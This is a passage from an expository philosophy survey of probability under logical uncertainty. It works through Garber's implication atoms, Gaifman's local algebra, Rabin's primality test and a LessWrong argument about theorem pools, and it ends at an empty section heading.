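Garber avoids the prohibition by using probabilities only for particular problems. He compares Bayesian theory to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the few sentences that matter to the problem. Some Bayesians have instead wanted to build a scientific robot that has a complete language for science and a probability for every sentence in it.

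Each of these sentences goes in as an atom. The calculator stores general relativity, for example, as the letter T, without its field equations. If the problem depends on whether A implies B, the sentence "A implies B" goes in as another atom, I. The three atoms A, B and I give a truth table with eight rows, which Garber treats as all the possible states of the world for the problem. Probabilities are coherent if no set of bets loses in every row. Since I is true in four rows and false in the other four, the agent can coherently give it any probability.

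So far I could stand for anything. To make it behave like an implication, Garber adds one equation:

P(A and B and I) = P(A and I)

This equation expresses modus ponens as a constraint on probabilities. It gives probability zero to the row in which A and I are true and B is false. If the agent becomes certain of I, the equation reduces to P(A and B) = P(A), which is Manfred's translation of "A implies B". While the agent is unsure of I, it can give some probability to "A and not-B" in the rows where I is false.

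The full system can have infinitely many atoms, with a separate implication atom for every pair of and/or/not sentences built from the original atoms. Garber proves that an agent can obey both the axioms and the equation while giving all of these implications probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, except those in which A is a tautology (true in every row of its truth table) and B is true in no row, which must have probability 0.

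When A is neither a tautology nor a contradiction, one way to prove the theorem is to let "A implies B" behave exactly like "not A". A and "A implies B" are then never true together, so the row that the equation forbids has probability zero. But an agent with these probabilities who learned that A implies B would conclude that A was false. The theorem shows that uncertainty about implications is consistent, but finding reasonable probabilities takes further work.

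### Learning that A implies B

Suppose the earlier agent, which gave probability 0.50 to "not A" and 0.25 to "A and B", has an atom I for "A implies B" and spreads its probability as follows.

| | I true | I false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| A and not B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| not A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |

The zero comes from Garber's equation. When the agent finds a proof that A implies B, it discards the column in which I is false and divides each entry in the other column by 0.40. The probability of "A and B" rises from 0.25 to 0.50, and the probability of "not A" stays at 0.50. The two prices now add up to 1, so the bookmaker can no longer profit by buying both tickets.

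The same procedure works for Savage's bettor. Let A be the axioms needed for the calculation, with probability 1, and let B be "the digit is 3". Before calculating, the bettor can coherently give probability 0.1 to both B and "A implies B". Garber's equation makes B certain given that A implies B, so a calculation that shows that A implies B raises the probability of B from 0.1 to 1.

Garber's own example has the form of the Mercury case. The evidence E is certain, the theory T has probability 0.4, and so does "T implies E". Garber divides the probability like this:

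- 0.3 to T being true and implying E
- 0.1 to T being true and not implying E
- 0.1 to T being false and implying E
- 0.5 to T being false and not implying E

When the agent learns that T implies E, its probability for T rises from 0.4 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Old evidence has helped to support a new theory without the agent violating any axiom.

The rise depends entirely on the agent's starting numbers. If T and "T implies E" were independent, the first entry would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and learning the implication would not change the probability of T. If the entry were 0.10, with the others adjusted to keep the same totals, learning the implication would lower the probability of T to 0.25. The entry can be anything from 0 to 0.4, so the new probability of T can be anything from 0 to 1. Garber shows that the discovery raises confidence in T exactly when the agent thinks T is more likely to imply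 E if T is true than if it is false. In the example, those chances are 75% and about 17%. Garber could not find an informative description of when this should hold.

Richard Jeffrey tried to supply one. The main condition in his argument is that the agent's confidence in T would not fall if it learned that T implies either E or not-E, without learning which. Eells found that reasonable agents can violate this condition. Suppose T has probability 0.6, and the agent gives 0.1 to its implying E and 0.1 to its implying not-E. Since E is certain, T must be false if it implies not-E. So even if T were certain to be true whenever it implied E, learning that it implied one or the other would lower its probability to 0.5 or less. Yet learning that T implies E could raise that probability to 0.9. Eells concludes that no general condition will pick out the right cases, because they depend too much on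 what the theory and the evidence are about. Jeffrey's own example illustrates this. If a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value for the effect of gravity on light, we would trust it less, since it would probably imply everything else too.

Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the whole approach. Physicists have nearly always held that Mercury's motion itself supports general relativity, whereas on Garber's account the support comes from "T implies E", which is essentially a statement of pure mathematics. Howson finds it bizarre that such a statement could confirm a theory about gravity. Discovering the implication may have raised Einstein's confidence, but a drug could have done that too. Howson prefers to ask how probable Mercury's motion would be if relativity were true and how probable if it were false, without first setting the motion's probability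 to 1. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) also denies that Bayesian analysis ever had a problem with old evidence.

Making this comparison requires knowing that relativity implies the observed motion, which Einstein did not know before the discovery. Howson may well be right about what confirmed relativity, but his solution applies to an agent that can already see what its theories imply, so it does not help someone betting on a digit of π.

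### Still certain of every tautology

Garber's agent can be unsure whether one atom implies another, but it must give probability 1 to every tautology it can build from its atoms. According to Eells, this requirement is both too strong and too weak. The agent must be certain even of tautologies too long for anyone to recognise. Yet it may doubt "everything that is red is red", because its logic does not analyse the word "everything" and so treats the whole sentence as an atom. A richer logic would change which truths the agent must be certain of, but they would still include some very hard ones and leave out some very easy ones.

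The agent may even have to be certain of one implication while being free to doubt another of the same form. Suppose T and E are both complicated and/or/not sentences, and T implies E by truth table alone. If T and E are entered as single letters, the agent can doubt the implication. If two other sentences with the same structure are entered with that structure visible, the agent must be certain of the corresponding conditional. Eells finds it hard to believe that anyone would see the connection in one pair and miss it in the other. Howson calls this selective blindness.

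Garber anticipated part of the objection. An agent can be certain that "if A then B" is true without being certain that it is a tautology, so it can coherently be unsure of the atom "A implies B". Garber admits that this looks odd and offers an optional fix, a rule that gives the atom probability 1 whenever the conditional is a tautology. This rule makes the agent more consistent by bringing it closer to logical omniscience.

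*Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a Bayesian agent needs to be omniscient only about "and", "or" and "not". Whether a bounded agent can meet that requirement depends on how many atoms it has. The calculator in the example has three, so its truth table has eight rows, which anybody can check. Garber intended his system for small problems, where this requirement is reasonable. With hundreds of atoms, no known method is sure to recognise every tautology in an acceptable time, so no one could build the agent described by the theorems about infinitely many atoms.

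### Does the new atom mean "implies"?

Garber's single equation is a weak constraint, and Garber acknowledges that "A and B" would satisfy it just as well as "A implies B". Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, thinks this undermines the solution. Anyone could say that Einstein must have learned something and give it a name. Garber's contribution was to identify what Einstein learned as the fact that T implies E, and that identification has no content if the atom could equally well mean something else.

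Garber also allows the atom to stand for looser relations, such as "E is a positive instance of T", but van Fraassen replies that these do not satisfy the equation. For example, a gas with pressure 2, volume 4 and temperature 8/r is a positive instance of the law PV = rT. The law could be true even if the gas had some other pressure, so the law and the relation together do not guarantee the data.

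The obvious way to strengthen the system is to add conditional proof, the other main rule for implication, which lets you conclude that A implies B if you can derive B by supposing A. In van Fraassen's probabilistic version, "A implies B" has probability 1 if the agent gives "A and not-B" probability zero and would continue to do so whatever it learned. Adding this rule defeats Garber's purpose.

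1. By Garber's equation, "A implies B" is never true together with "A and not-B", except with probability zero. So "A implies B" is at most as probable as the conditional "if A then B", which is false only when A is true and B is false.
2. Now let the agent learn that the conditional is true. "A and not-B" drops to zero, and since ordinary updating never raises a probability from zero, it stays there whatever the agent learns afterwards. By the new rule, "A implies B" now has probability 1.
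3. So "A implies B" is certain given the conditional, which means that it is at least as probable as the conditional. By step 1 it is also at most as probable, and the two are equal.

In the Mercury example, E is certain, so "if T then E" is certain too. "T implies E" must then have probability 1 instead of 0.4, and Einstein cannot discover it because he is already certain of it.

The argument depends heavily on whether van Fraassen's rule is a fair version of conditional proof. A person can be certain of "if T then E" just because they are certain of E, without having derived anything from T. Garber had already rejected a similar rule for that reason and because it brings back the old-evidence problem. Van Fraassen sees the difficulty, but replies that a better rule would have to refer to the probabilities the agent would have had without the evidence, and he thinks nobody can say what those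 would have been. The argument gives good reason to doubt that an agent's probabilities alone can define "implies". An agent that could check proofs would have another way to tell an implication from a true conditional, but the user of Garber's calculator has to do that checking.

Garber also warns that each added rule brings the agent closer to omniscience. For example, his equation does not guarantee that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. An agent that is certain of both implications will be certain of the conditional "if A then C", but may still give a low probability to "A implies C". A rule against this would be sensible for a chain of two implications, but applied repeatedly, it would also cover a chain of a million.

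### Betting on letters

Replacing a sentence with a letter gives a schema, a pattern that many sentences can fit. Garber's agent is coherent about the schema, in the sense that no set of bets loses on every assignment of true and false to the letters. But the agent bets on actual sentences, and a bet on "the digit is 3" pays according to arithmetic, which allows only one result. In Howson's view, the agent's probabilities may be coherent only as long as the bets are not about the content of the sentences.

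The agent that was surer of rain than of clouds illustrates the difficulty. It lost money whatever the weather. Yet its probabilities are coherent once each sentence is replaced by a letter, because the truth table then has a row with rain and no clouds. The agent would make 80 pence in that row, but it never rains without clouds.

Garber insists that the sentences keep their meaning. Their structure is not entered into the calculator, but the user relies on it to know what the probabilities are about, to decide which probabilities to enter, and to judge whether an observation has made a sentence true. So a sensible user would notice that rain implies clouds and give that implication probability 1, and Garber's equation would then require clouds to be at least as probable as rain. For the digit of π, the user enters 0.1 because there is nothing comparable to notice. This defence is reasonable,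 but it means that the foolish bettor and the sensible one differ in the thinking they do before using the calculator, and Garber's system has no rules for that thinking.

Eells suggests that the missing rule should depend on complexity, so that an agent must recognise simple logical facts but may miss hard ones. He does not develop a measure of complexity. The number of steps in a proof is an obvious candidate, though the philosopher Haim Gaifman criticised limits of that kind in 2004.

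Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe one state of mind by a family of probability assignments, each of which guides the agent's choices under different conditions. As the agent's attention shifts, different pieces of obvious logical information become available to it. A person pricing a ticket on rain might not think of clouds, but would see the connection as soon as somebody offered a bet on both. This is closer to how people miss things than a boundary between one kind of logic and another, though it needs a way to say which facts are obvious. *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) treats Garber's system as one well-known attempt at a problem that still has no agreed solution.

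## Gaifman's finite set of sentences, 2004

Eells wanted a rule that holds an agent to simple logical facts but lets it miss hard ones. The simplest such rule would limit the length of proofs, requiring the agent to respect an implication only if its proof takes, say, ten steps or fewer. In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Haim Gaifman explains why such a limit fails and proposes instead to restrict which sentences a proof may contain.

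### Why a limit on steps fails

Suppose B follows from A in six steps, C follows from B in another six, and the shortest proof of C from A takes all twelve. With a limit of ten steps, the agent must have P(A) ≤ P(B) and P(B) ≤ P(C). The proof of C from A is too long to constrain their probabilities directly, but the two inequalities together still imply P(A) ≤ P(C). The agent therefore cannot give A a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.4, because the probability of B would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4.

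So if every sentence has a probability, the limit has little effect. A chain of 12,000 steps breaks into 2,000 pieces of six steps each, and the agent has to respect all the pieces at once. Elga and Rayo give the same argument for any notion of an "obvious" implication. If the probability never falls from one sentence in a chain to the next, the last sentence cannot be less probable than the first. An agent that has a single probability for each sentence and respects every obvious implication must therefore also respect many that are not obvious.

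A lower limit has the same defect. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, consider an agent whose only rule lets it infer either part of "X and Y". From "(A and B) and (A and B)", the agent can infer "A and B" in one step and A in a second. With a limit of one step, "(A and B) and (A and B)" does not count as implying A, but its probability still cannot exceed A's.

The limit also means that equivalence need not be transitive. If two sentences count as equivalent when each follows from the other within ten steps, A can be equivalent to B, and B to C, without A being equivalent to C. The agent then cannot consistently sort its sentences into groups that share a probability.

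### Proofs that stay inside the set

Gaifman fixes a finite set of sentences, L, that are available for proofs. A local proof is a proof of any length in which every line belongs to L. If one local proof leads from A to B and another leads from B to C, the agent can write the second after the first, and every line still belongs to L. So A implies C locally, and the mismatch that a step limit creates cannot arise.

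A long chain can now fail to constrain the agent's probabilities if L lacks one of its sentences. In the twelve-step example, suppose L contains every sentence in the chain except one between B and C, and no other local route leads from B to C. The agent must still have P(A) ≤ P(B), but it may set P(A) = 0.6, P(B) = 0.7 and P(C) = 0.4. If it later adds the missing sentence to L, it must raise P(C), lower P(A) and P(B), or do some of both.

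Because L is finite, the agent can find every sentence that has a local proof. It marks the axioms in L, then marks any sentence in L that follows from marked sentences by a rule, and repeats this until a pass marks nothing new. Suppose L has 1,000 sentences and modus ponens is the only rule. The agent compares at most a million pairs in each pass, and there are at most about a thousand passes, so a billion comparisons are enough. To find out what follows from A, the agent marks A along with the axioms and runs the procedure again. This doesn't conflict with Church and Turing's result, since the procedure determines only whether a sentence has a proof inside L. An unmarked sentence may well have a proof that uses sentences outside L.

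The rules for probabilities are the familiar ones with local proof in place of full implication. Written out as four conditions, they are:

- (I) P(A) is never below 0 or above 1.
- (II) If B has a local proof from sentences that all have probability 1, then P(B) = 1. The axioms in L have probability 1.
- (III) If B has a local proof from A, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
- (IV) If there is a local proof that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

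Each condition applies only when the sentences in it have probabilities. Gaifman's P is a partial function, which means that it has no value for some inputs. A sentence outside L has no probability, which is different from having a probability of zero or one half.

The argument about chains needs every sentence in the chain to have a probability, so it does not apply to Gaifman's proposal, which gives probabilities only to sentences in L. The agent respects every step between sentences in L and stops at the first sentence outside it. Within L the agent is still omniscient, in that it must be certain of everything that has a local proof from what it is certain of.

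### The local algebra

If two sentences each have a local proof from the other, condition (III) gives them the same probability. The agent can therefore put them in one class and treat them as having the same content. When L contains the necessary combinations, "and", "or" and "not" work on these classes as they do on ordinary events, such as the results of rolling a die. The classes then form a Boolean algebra, which is local because it depends on L.

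For a large number n, let p be "n is divisible by 6" and q be "n is divisible by 3". If L contains no proof connecting them, the agent has to allow for four cases: both true, only p, only q, and neither. A local proof that p implies q removes the case in which only p is true. The remaining three cases give 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 classes of sentences instead of 16, and the agent gives each case a probability, with the three adding up to 1. If the agent also carries out the divisions and adds their lines to L, only one case remains, and p and q each have probability 0 or 1. Every addition to L can remove cases, and an agent that could add all of arithmetic would be using full implication again.

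Garber also listed cases and ruled some out, but his agent represents "A implies B" by an extra atom, and van Fraassen objected that the atom might mean anything. That objection doesn't apply to Gaifman's agent, which either has an actual proof in L or does not. But Garber's agent can give the implication a probability in advance and then update on it by the ordinary rule. When Gaifman's agent discovers a proof, L changes, and the four conditions then exclude some of the old probabilities without determining which of the permitted new ones to adopt.

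The first version of the proposal also allows L to contain A and B but not "A and B", in which case the agent has a price for a bet on each sentence but none for a bet that both are true. Gaifman's second version closes the set under "and", "or" and "not", so it contains every sentence that these words can build from its members. The set is then infinite, but its sentences have only finitely many different contents. Three unrelated sentences, for example, give a truth table with eight rows, so their combinations, however long, fall into at most 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 classes with the same content.

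Closing the set makes the theory tidier, but the agent must then recognise every tautology it can build from its starting sentences. A computer can do this immediately for 20 starting sentences, but with 300 the agent faces the same intractable search as Garber's agent. The first version avoids this problem because L can contain a long tautology without containing the sentences needed to prove it. The first version is therefore the better model of an agent with limited resources, despite its gaps.

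### Which sentences can have probabilities

Suppose an agent gives probability 1 to A and to "if A then B". Hacking's agent could still give B a probability of 0.3, as long as it had not inferred B from them. Gaifman does not allow this. If B belongs to L, then A, "if A then B" and B form a local proof of B, and condition (II) requires P(B) = 1. If B is outside L, it has no probability.

This does not rule out the bet on the trillionth prime, which everybody wants to allow. The bettor may give "it ends in 3" a probability of 1/4, even though the axioms are certain and imply it, because L leaves out the sentences needed to derive it. L contains the axioms, the four sentences "it ends in 1", "it ends in 3", "it ends in 7" and "it ends in 9", and the short proof that excludes the other six digits. It does not contain "the 10,000th prime is 104,729" or the many similar sentences needed to count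 up to the trillionth prime. So none of the four sentences has a local proof, and condition (IV) requires only that their probabilities add up to 1.

A sentence can therefore have a probability strictly between 0 and 1 only if it belongs to L and no local proof from premises the agent is certain about can prove or refute it. The agent's ignorance comes from gaps earlier in the proof, not from the last step, because an agent that has both premises and is considering the conclusion can infer it.

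Elga and Rayo describe a case where this matters. Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a logic problem by noon. Only seconds remain, but Moriarty has carelessly left a note with the answer within reach. A coherent Watson, like Savage's coherent bettor, would gain nothing by looking. On Gaifman's account, L can include the possible answers without the proof of the right one. If there are three possible answers and Watson gives each a probability of 1/3, looking at the note raises his chance of survival from 1/3 to 1.

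### A number that passes ten tests

Gaifman's account also explains why it is reasonable to use a standard method in computing, Michael Rabin's randomised test for whether a number is prime, published in 1980. The test takes a fraction of a second for a number n with 100 digits, whereas the brute-force proof divides n by every number from 2 up to its square root, which means roughly 10<sup>50</sup> divisions.

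The test chooses a random number a between 1 and n − 1. It writes n − 1 as a power of 2 times an odd number d and finds the remainder when a<sup>d</sup> is divided by n. It then repeatedly squares the remainder, each time dividing by n and keeping only the new remainder. If n is an odd prime, either the first remainder is 1 or n − 1 appears among the remainders before the exponent reaches n − 1. If neither happens, n is certainly not prime.

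The test can succeed or fail on 91, which is 7 × 13. Since 90 = 2 × 45, the test uses only the remainder when a<sup>45</sup> is divided by 91. Choosing a = 2 gives a remainder of 57, which proves that 91 is not prime. Choosing a = 10 gives 90, which is consistent with 91 being prime. Of the 90 possible choices, 18 are misleading like this. Rabin proved that for any odd number that is not prime, at most a quarter of the choices are misleading.

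If n is not prime, its chance of passing ten independent tests is therefore at most (1/4)<sup>10</sup> = 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in a million. If n is prime, it always passes. Suppose the agent's probability that n is prime was 1/1000 before the tests. By Bayes' rule, its probability after ten passes is at least

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 2<sup>−20</sup>) ≈ 0.99905

which is just above 1 − 2<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.99902. A higher starting probability gives a higher result. For a number with 100 digits, the rule that the chance of being prime is about 1/ln n gives 1 in 230, and it stays above 1 in 1,000 up to about 434 digits. So a starting figure of 1/1000 is cautious.

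The one-in-a-million figure is an ordinary probability about the random choice of a. But the starting probability of 1/1000 is for an arithmetical sentence, so a coherent agent that is certain of arithmetic could not use it. Gaifman's agent can have an intermediate probability because L contains "n is prime", Rabin's theorem and the test results, but not the lines of the brute-force proof. There are also faster ways to prove that a number is prime, and an agent that used one would add the lines of that proof to L and become certain. Until then, it applies Bayes' rule in the usual way.

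Checking examples can also support a general claim. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, quotes such a claim from Gödel: for every n, at least one digit between the n-th and the n²-th digits of π is nonzero. Gödel thought the probability of this claim approaches 1 as people check it for larger n. The logician George Boolos asked how anyone would calculate the probability, and at which n it would pass 0.999.

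Gaifman's conditions explain why confirming an instance of a general claim raises the claim's probability. The claim implies each of its instances in one step, so if the claim has a probability of 0.5 and an unchecked instance has 0.9, confirming the instance raises the claim's probability to 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. But the conditions cannot be used to answer Boolos, because other starting probabilities would satisfy them equally well.

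### Mersenne's mistake

In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne listed exponents for which he believed that 2 raised to that power, minus 1, was prime. One of them was 67. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 is not prime, and in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole found its factors:

2<sup>67</sup> − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Suppose Mersenne was certain both of arithmetic and of his claim that 2^67 − 1 is prime. These beliefs contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence. With full implication, he would have to give probability 1 to both "2 + 2 = 5" and its negation, so no coherent set of probabilities could represent his beliefs. Yet Mersenne was an able mathematician whose other opinions remained sensible, and Gaifman uses the case to show how an error can leave a person's other beliefs unaffected.

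The proof that Mersenne was wrong uses sentences he did not have, such as Cole's multiplication. As long as those sentences are outside L, no local proof leads to a contradiction, and the error does not affect what he thinks about 2 + 2. It does affect the sentences that local proofs connect to it. Euclid proved that if 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 is prime, then 2<sup>66</sup> × (2<sup>67</sup> − 1) is a perfect number, one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Anyone with Euclid's theorem and Mersenne's belief in L must also accept the false conclusion that this number is perfect.

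Once Cole's multiplication is added to L, the contradiction has a local proof and the old probabilities violate the conditions. Ordinary updating never lowers a probability of 1, so Mersenne would have to withdraw his certainty and choose new probabilities. If he had given the claim probability 0.95, the conditions would have required him to change it to 0. Agents therefore have a reason to reserve probability 1 for what they have proved.

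### What settles a bet?

In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane object to Gaifman's local algebra and propose measuring how incoherent a person is instead. One of their objections is that it can be unclear what would settle a bet in the bettor's favour. A bet on a horse pays in the states of the world where the horse wins. The ten-second bettor's local algebra has four cases, one for each possible last digit of the trillionth prime, but no state of the world corresponds to that digit being 7.

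Suppose the bettor charges 25 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the digit is 3. This price is fair according to the local algebra, because the bettor gains 25 pence in three cases and loses 75 pence in the fourth. But according to arithmetic, the bettor is sure to lose 75 pence. If the bet depends on the local algebra instead of arithmetic, there is nothing to check to find out who has won.

The best reply is that arithmetic settles the bet, while the local algebra lists the results that the bettor cannot yet exclude. Somebody with a faster computer can find the digit tomorrow and make the bettor pay. MacFie accepts such bets, and holds that fair odds measure uncertainty about mathematics as well as any other uncertainty. He considers only decidable problems, which some algorithm can always answer, because a bet on a sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted has no defined result.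 Gaifman's L may include such sentences, possibly Gödel's claim about the digits of π, and the objection still holds for them.

Pettigrew develops Hacking's idea of possibility to explain why a sure loss need not make the bettor irrational, even when arithmetic settles the bet. He argues that a choice is irrational if some alternative is better in every case the agent has not ruled out. It is not enough for an alternative to be better in every logically possible case, since the agent may be in no position to know which cases those are. The bettor has not ruled out 1, 7 or 9, and the sale makes money in all three cases.

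Pettigrew illustrates how this standard becomes stricter as an agent learns. Let C be the sentence "A or B", and suppose the agent has not yet noticed this structure. It treats all eight combinations of truth values for A, B and C as possible, and it may assign any probabilities, such as 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to C. Once the agent notices that C is "A or B", four combinations remain. If it keeps the same probabilities for A and B, it must give C a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. If it then learns that A and B cannot both be true, three combinations remain and C must have a probability of exactly 0.8. Adding proofs to Gaifman's L has the same effect, so this defence of Hacking's agent also applies to Gaifman's agent.

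Judging a single bet is also difficult because, as MacFie notes, the best possible answer to one mathematical question is always the truth, so a person who happened to guess 3 with certainty would do better than the careful bettor. He therefore assesses a method of assigning probabilities over a whole class of questions. Someone who charges 25 pence for the same ticket on each of 1,000 large primes chosen at random will pay out on about 250 of them and roughly break even. This justifies the price of 25 pence, but only by reference to the whole family of primes, and Gaifman's conditions don't specify which family a sentence belongs to.

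### Do people's doubts fit a local algebra?

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane also ask why a person's doubts should match any local algebra. A student can have every line of a proof, but in the wrong order, and still doubt the conclusion. Gaifman's conditions would require the student to be certain of it, because a local proof exists. Gaifman limits which sentences the agent can use, but assumes that the agent uses them perfectly.

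Skipper and Bjerring make a similar complaint about Garber. They argue that people fail to be logically omniscient mainly because they have limited resources for reasoning in the language they have, and that removing sentences from the language misrepresents that failure. The complaint has less force against Gaifman, because the sentences missing from his set are often lines of a calculation that nobody has had time to carry out. But it does apply to the example of the student, where no line is missing from the set.

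Chess provides many such cases. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes a weak player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knew where the bishop could go, which replies were available and how each would end. Explaining the mistake would not tell the player any new fact. Schwarz thinks the problem is access to information, and notes that people can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight. Gaifman's approach could represent the mistake only by leaving out of L some sentence that the player would have accepted at once if asked.

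One can defend this by taking L to contain only the sentences the player is actually considering, not all those the player would accept. L would then change from moment to moment. In an example from Elga and Rayo that fits this reading, two people are trying to find an English word that ends in "mt". Both can spell "dreamt", but only one of them thinks of it. For the other, the sentence "'dreamt' ends in 'mt'" is outside L until somebody mentions the word. This reading is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since one can explain almost any lapse afterwards by removing a sentence from L.

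The local algebra can also be defended as a standard for reasoning instead of a description of how people reason. A student who has every line of a proof available and still doubts the conclusion has made a mistake they could correct without learning anything more. It seems fair to call that a failure of reasoning when L has 20 sentences, but much less fair when it has a million. A computer that runs the marking procedure on a set of moderate size can meet the standard. So the objection is strong if the local algebra is meant to describe human doubt, but weaker if it is meant as a design for a bounded agent.

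Skipper and Bjerring prefer to keep the limit on steps and apply it to what an agent can work out next. They represent a state of mind as a collection of lists of sentences, which can be incomplete or contradictory, with a probability for each list. Suppose an agent gives 0.5 to a list that contains A and "if A then B", 0.2 to a list that contains only B, and 0.3 to a list that contains only A. Its probability for B is 0.2, because only the second list contains B. One application of modus ponens adds B to the first list and raises the probability to 0.7.

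On this account, the failure of transitivity is harmless. An agent that is certain of A and can take ten steps at a time can become certain of B in one stretch of reasoning and of C in the next. But before it has done any reasoning, it does not have to respect even the shortest implications, so it may be surer of rain than of clouds. Gaifman's conditions forbid this as soon as L contains the two sentences and the proof that connects them.

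## The argument that unproved sentences are only strings of symbols, 2012 to 2014

Gaifman's agent has no probability for a sentence outside its finite set. The robot in the ten-second game needs one even for such a sentence, because it must name a digit before the time runs out. Manfred, who devised the game, wants every true or false mathematical statement to have a probability, and argues that when time is limited these probabilities can depend only on what the agent has proved. The informal argument has seven steps. Here AB means "A and B", and P(A|C) is the probability of A given C, the agent's background information, which includes the axioms.

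1. "A implies B" translates into the equation P(AB|C) = P(A|C).
2. By the product rule, P(B|AC) = P(AB|C) / P(A|C). If A is certain, this makes B certain too. Repeating the step carries certainty from the axioms to every theorem.
3. An agent with limited resources cannot prove every theorem, so for this agent the chain must break somewhere.
4. The product rule must not be the link that breaks, because the agent's beliefs would then violate one of the requirements from which Cox derived the rules of probability.
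5. The agent must therefore restrict the equation in step 1. It might use the equation only during its first ten seconds of deduction, or only within 10<sup>6</sup> steps of the axioms.
6. Beyond the limit, the agent cannot use the implications that connect a sentence to others. To this agent the sentence is "really just a string of symbols".
7. The agent may therefore base the sentence's probability only on facts about it that are already in the theorem pool, the finite set of theorems that the agent has proved.

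Manfred says that *if* limited resources are like a limited ability to use implication, then we know how the robot should assign its probabilities. To make the comparison exact, the post describes an imaginary agent that has unlimited computing power but can deduce only a small pool of theorems. A real robot should assign the probabilities that this agent would assign if it had the same pool.

Manfred's example of a sentence beyond the limit is 1 + 1 = 2. Let A be the axiom 1 + 0 = 1 and B be 1 + 1 = 2, and suppose the agent has run out of time before proving B. It may still write P(AB) = P(A) × P(B|A), because the product rule holds for any two sentences. Since A is certain, this reduces to P(AB) = P(B), which does not constrain P(B). The agent may not write P(A) = P(B). That equation is true for an agent that knows how addition works, but it is a new fact about B that this agent would have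 to prove first.

The two limits in step 5 define the pool differently. With a limit of ten seconds, the pool depends on how the agent searches. It could work from the shortest theorems to longer ones, or look for theorems relevant to one question. A limit of a million steps, if it means that a proof of that length exists, gives every agent the same pool, but no computer could collect it. Even if a prover had only two choices at each step, there would be 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> sequences of choices to try, a number with 301,030 digits. The time limit is therefore the better model of a bounded agent, and the pool is what the agent has managed to prove.

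### What deduction leaves blank

When the agent stops, the sentences it has proved have probability 1 and those it has refuted have probability 0. It may also have proved some relations, such as P(AB) = 0, without proving or refuting either A or B. Manfred calls everything else a "blank plain of 'undefined.'"

An undefined probability is different from a probability of one half. The sum rule requires P(A) and P(not-A) to add up to 1, which 0.9 and 0.1 do as well as 0.5 and 0.5. Manfred takes from Jaynes a distinction between rules that constrain how probabilities fit together, such as the product rule, and rules that supply starting probabilities. One rule of the second kind is that two sentences should have the same probability if the agent has equivalent information about them. Manfred uses another, maximum entropy, to assign the undefined probabilities while adding the least information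 beyond what the agent has proved. Which probabilities this produces, and whether they are sensible, is a separate question from whether the theorem pool is the right input.

To use its pool, the agent must still understand "and", "or" and "not". Suppose the robot has proved that the trillionth prime does not end in both 1 and 3. If it treated "it ends in 1 and it ends in 3" as just another string, it could give that string probability 0 and still give each ending a probability of 0.9. Once it understands "and", it can see that the two probabilities must not add up to more than 1. So step 6 applies only to the simplest sentences, such as equations, which the agent treats as atoms. The robot must be certain that the prime either ends in 3 or does not, even though it cannot analyze "ends in 3" any further.

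A commenter on the 2012 post asked what would happen if the robot gave A, B, AB and "A and not-B" a probability of 1/2 each. These numbers are inconsistent, because the probabilities of AB and "A and not-B" should add up to P(A), which is 1/2, but they add up to 1. The robot could restore consistency by setting either of the two to zero, but the two choices would lead to opposite beliefs. Manfred replied that the robot might store AB as a single atom and, by bad luck, make it more probable than A. This could not cause mathematical trouble until the robot proved that the atom was the conjunction of A and B, and the maximum-entropy rule would then remove the conflict. The reply is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the robot understand "and", because if the robot can see the word "and" in the sentence, it has nothing left to prove.

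That requirement also weakens step 5 more than the post acknowledges. Suppose the robot has proved p and "if p then q", and time runs out before it writes down q. According to steps 5 and 6, q should now be a mere string. But the probabilities must agree with the pool, and q is true in every row of the truth table where p and "if p then q" are both true, so q gets probability 1 anyway. In the comments, Manfred describes the robot as able to do unlimited probabilistic logic on its finite pool. The time limit therefore stops the robot's deductions but does not restrict the use of modus ponens in assigning probabilities.

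The same applies to long chains. If the pool contains a conditional for each link of a 12,000-step chain, the robot must respect the whole chain, much as Gaifman's argument against step limits would suggest. The robot is still not omniscient about arithmetic, because the pool is finite and lacks most of the conditionals it would need. But Manfred restricts only implication that depends on numbers, equality and "for every". Implication between and/or/not sentences remains unrestricted, and no known method is guaranteed to handle that with a few hundred atoms.

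One commenter similarly objected that calculating probabilities may be among the worst uses of a bounded robot's time, because outside toy problems it often requires considering every combination of the variables. To win the cookie, the robot only has to find a digit that is at least as likely as any other, and it can sometimes show that one option beats another without evaluating either. Manfred thought this approach too narrow, because it fails when the prizes differ and because a stored number is a convenient way to combine many pieces of information. The commenter answered that the robot could compare probability times utility in the same way. That seems right for a single decision, but it is less clear how a robot that stored only comparisons would carry what it had learned to the next one.

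### The calculator that adds one

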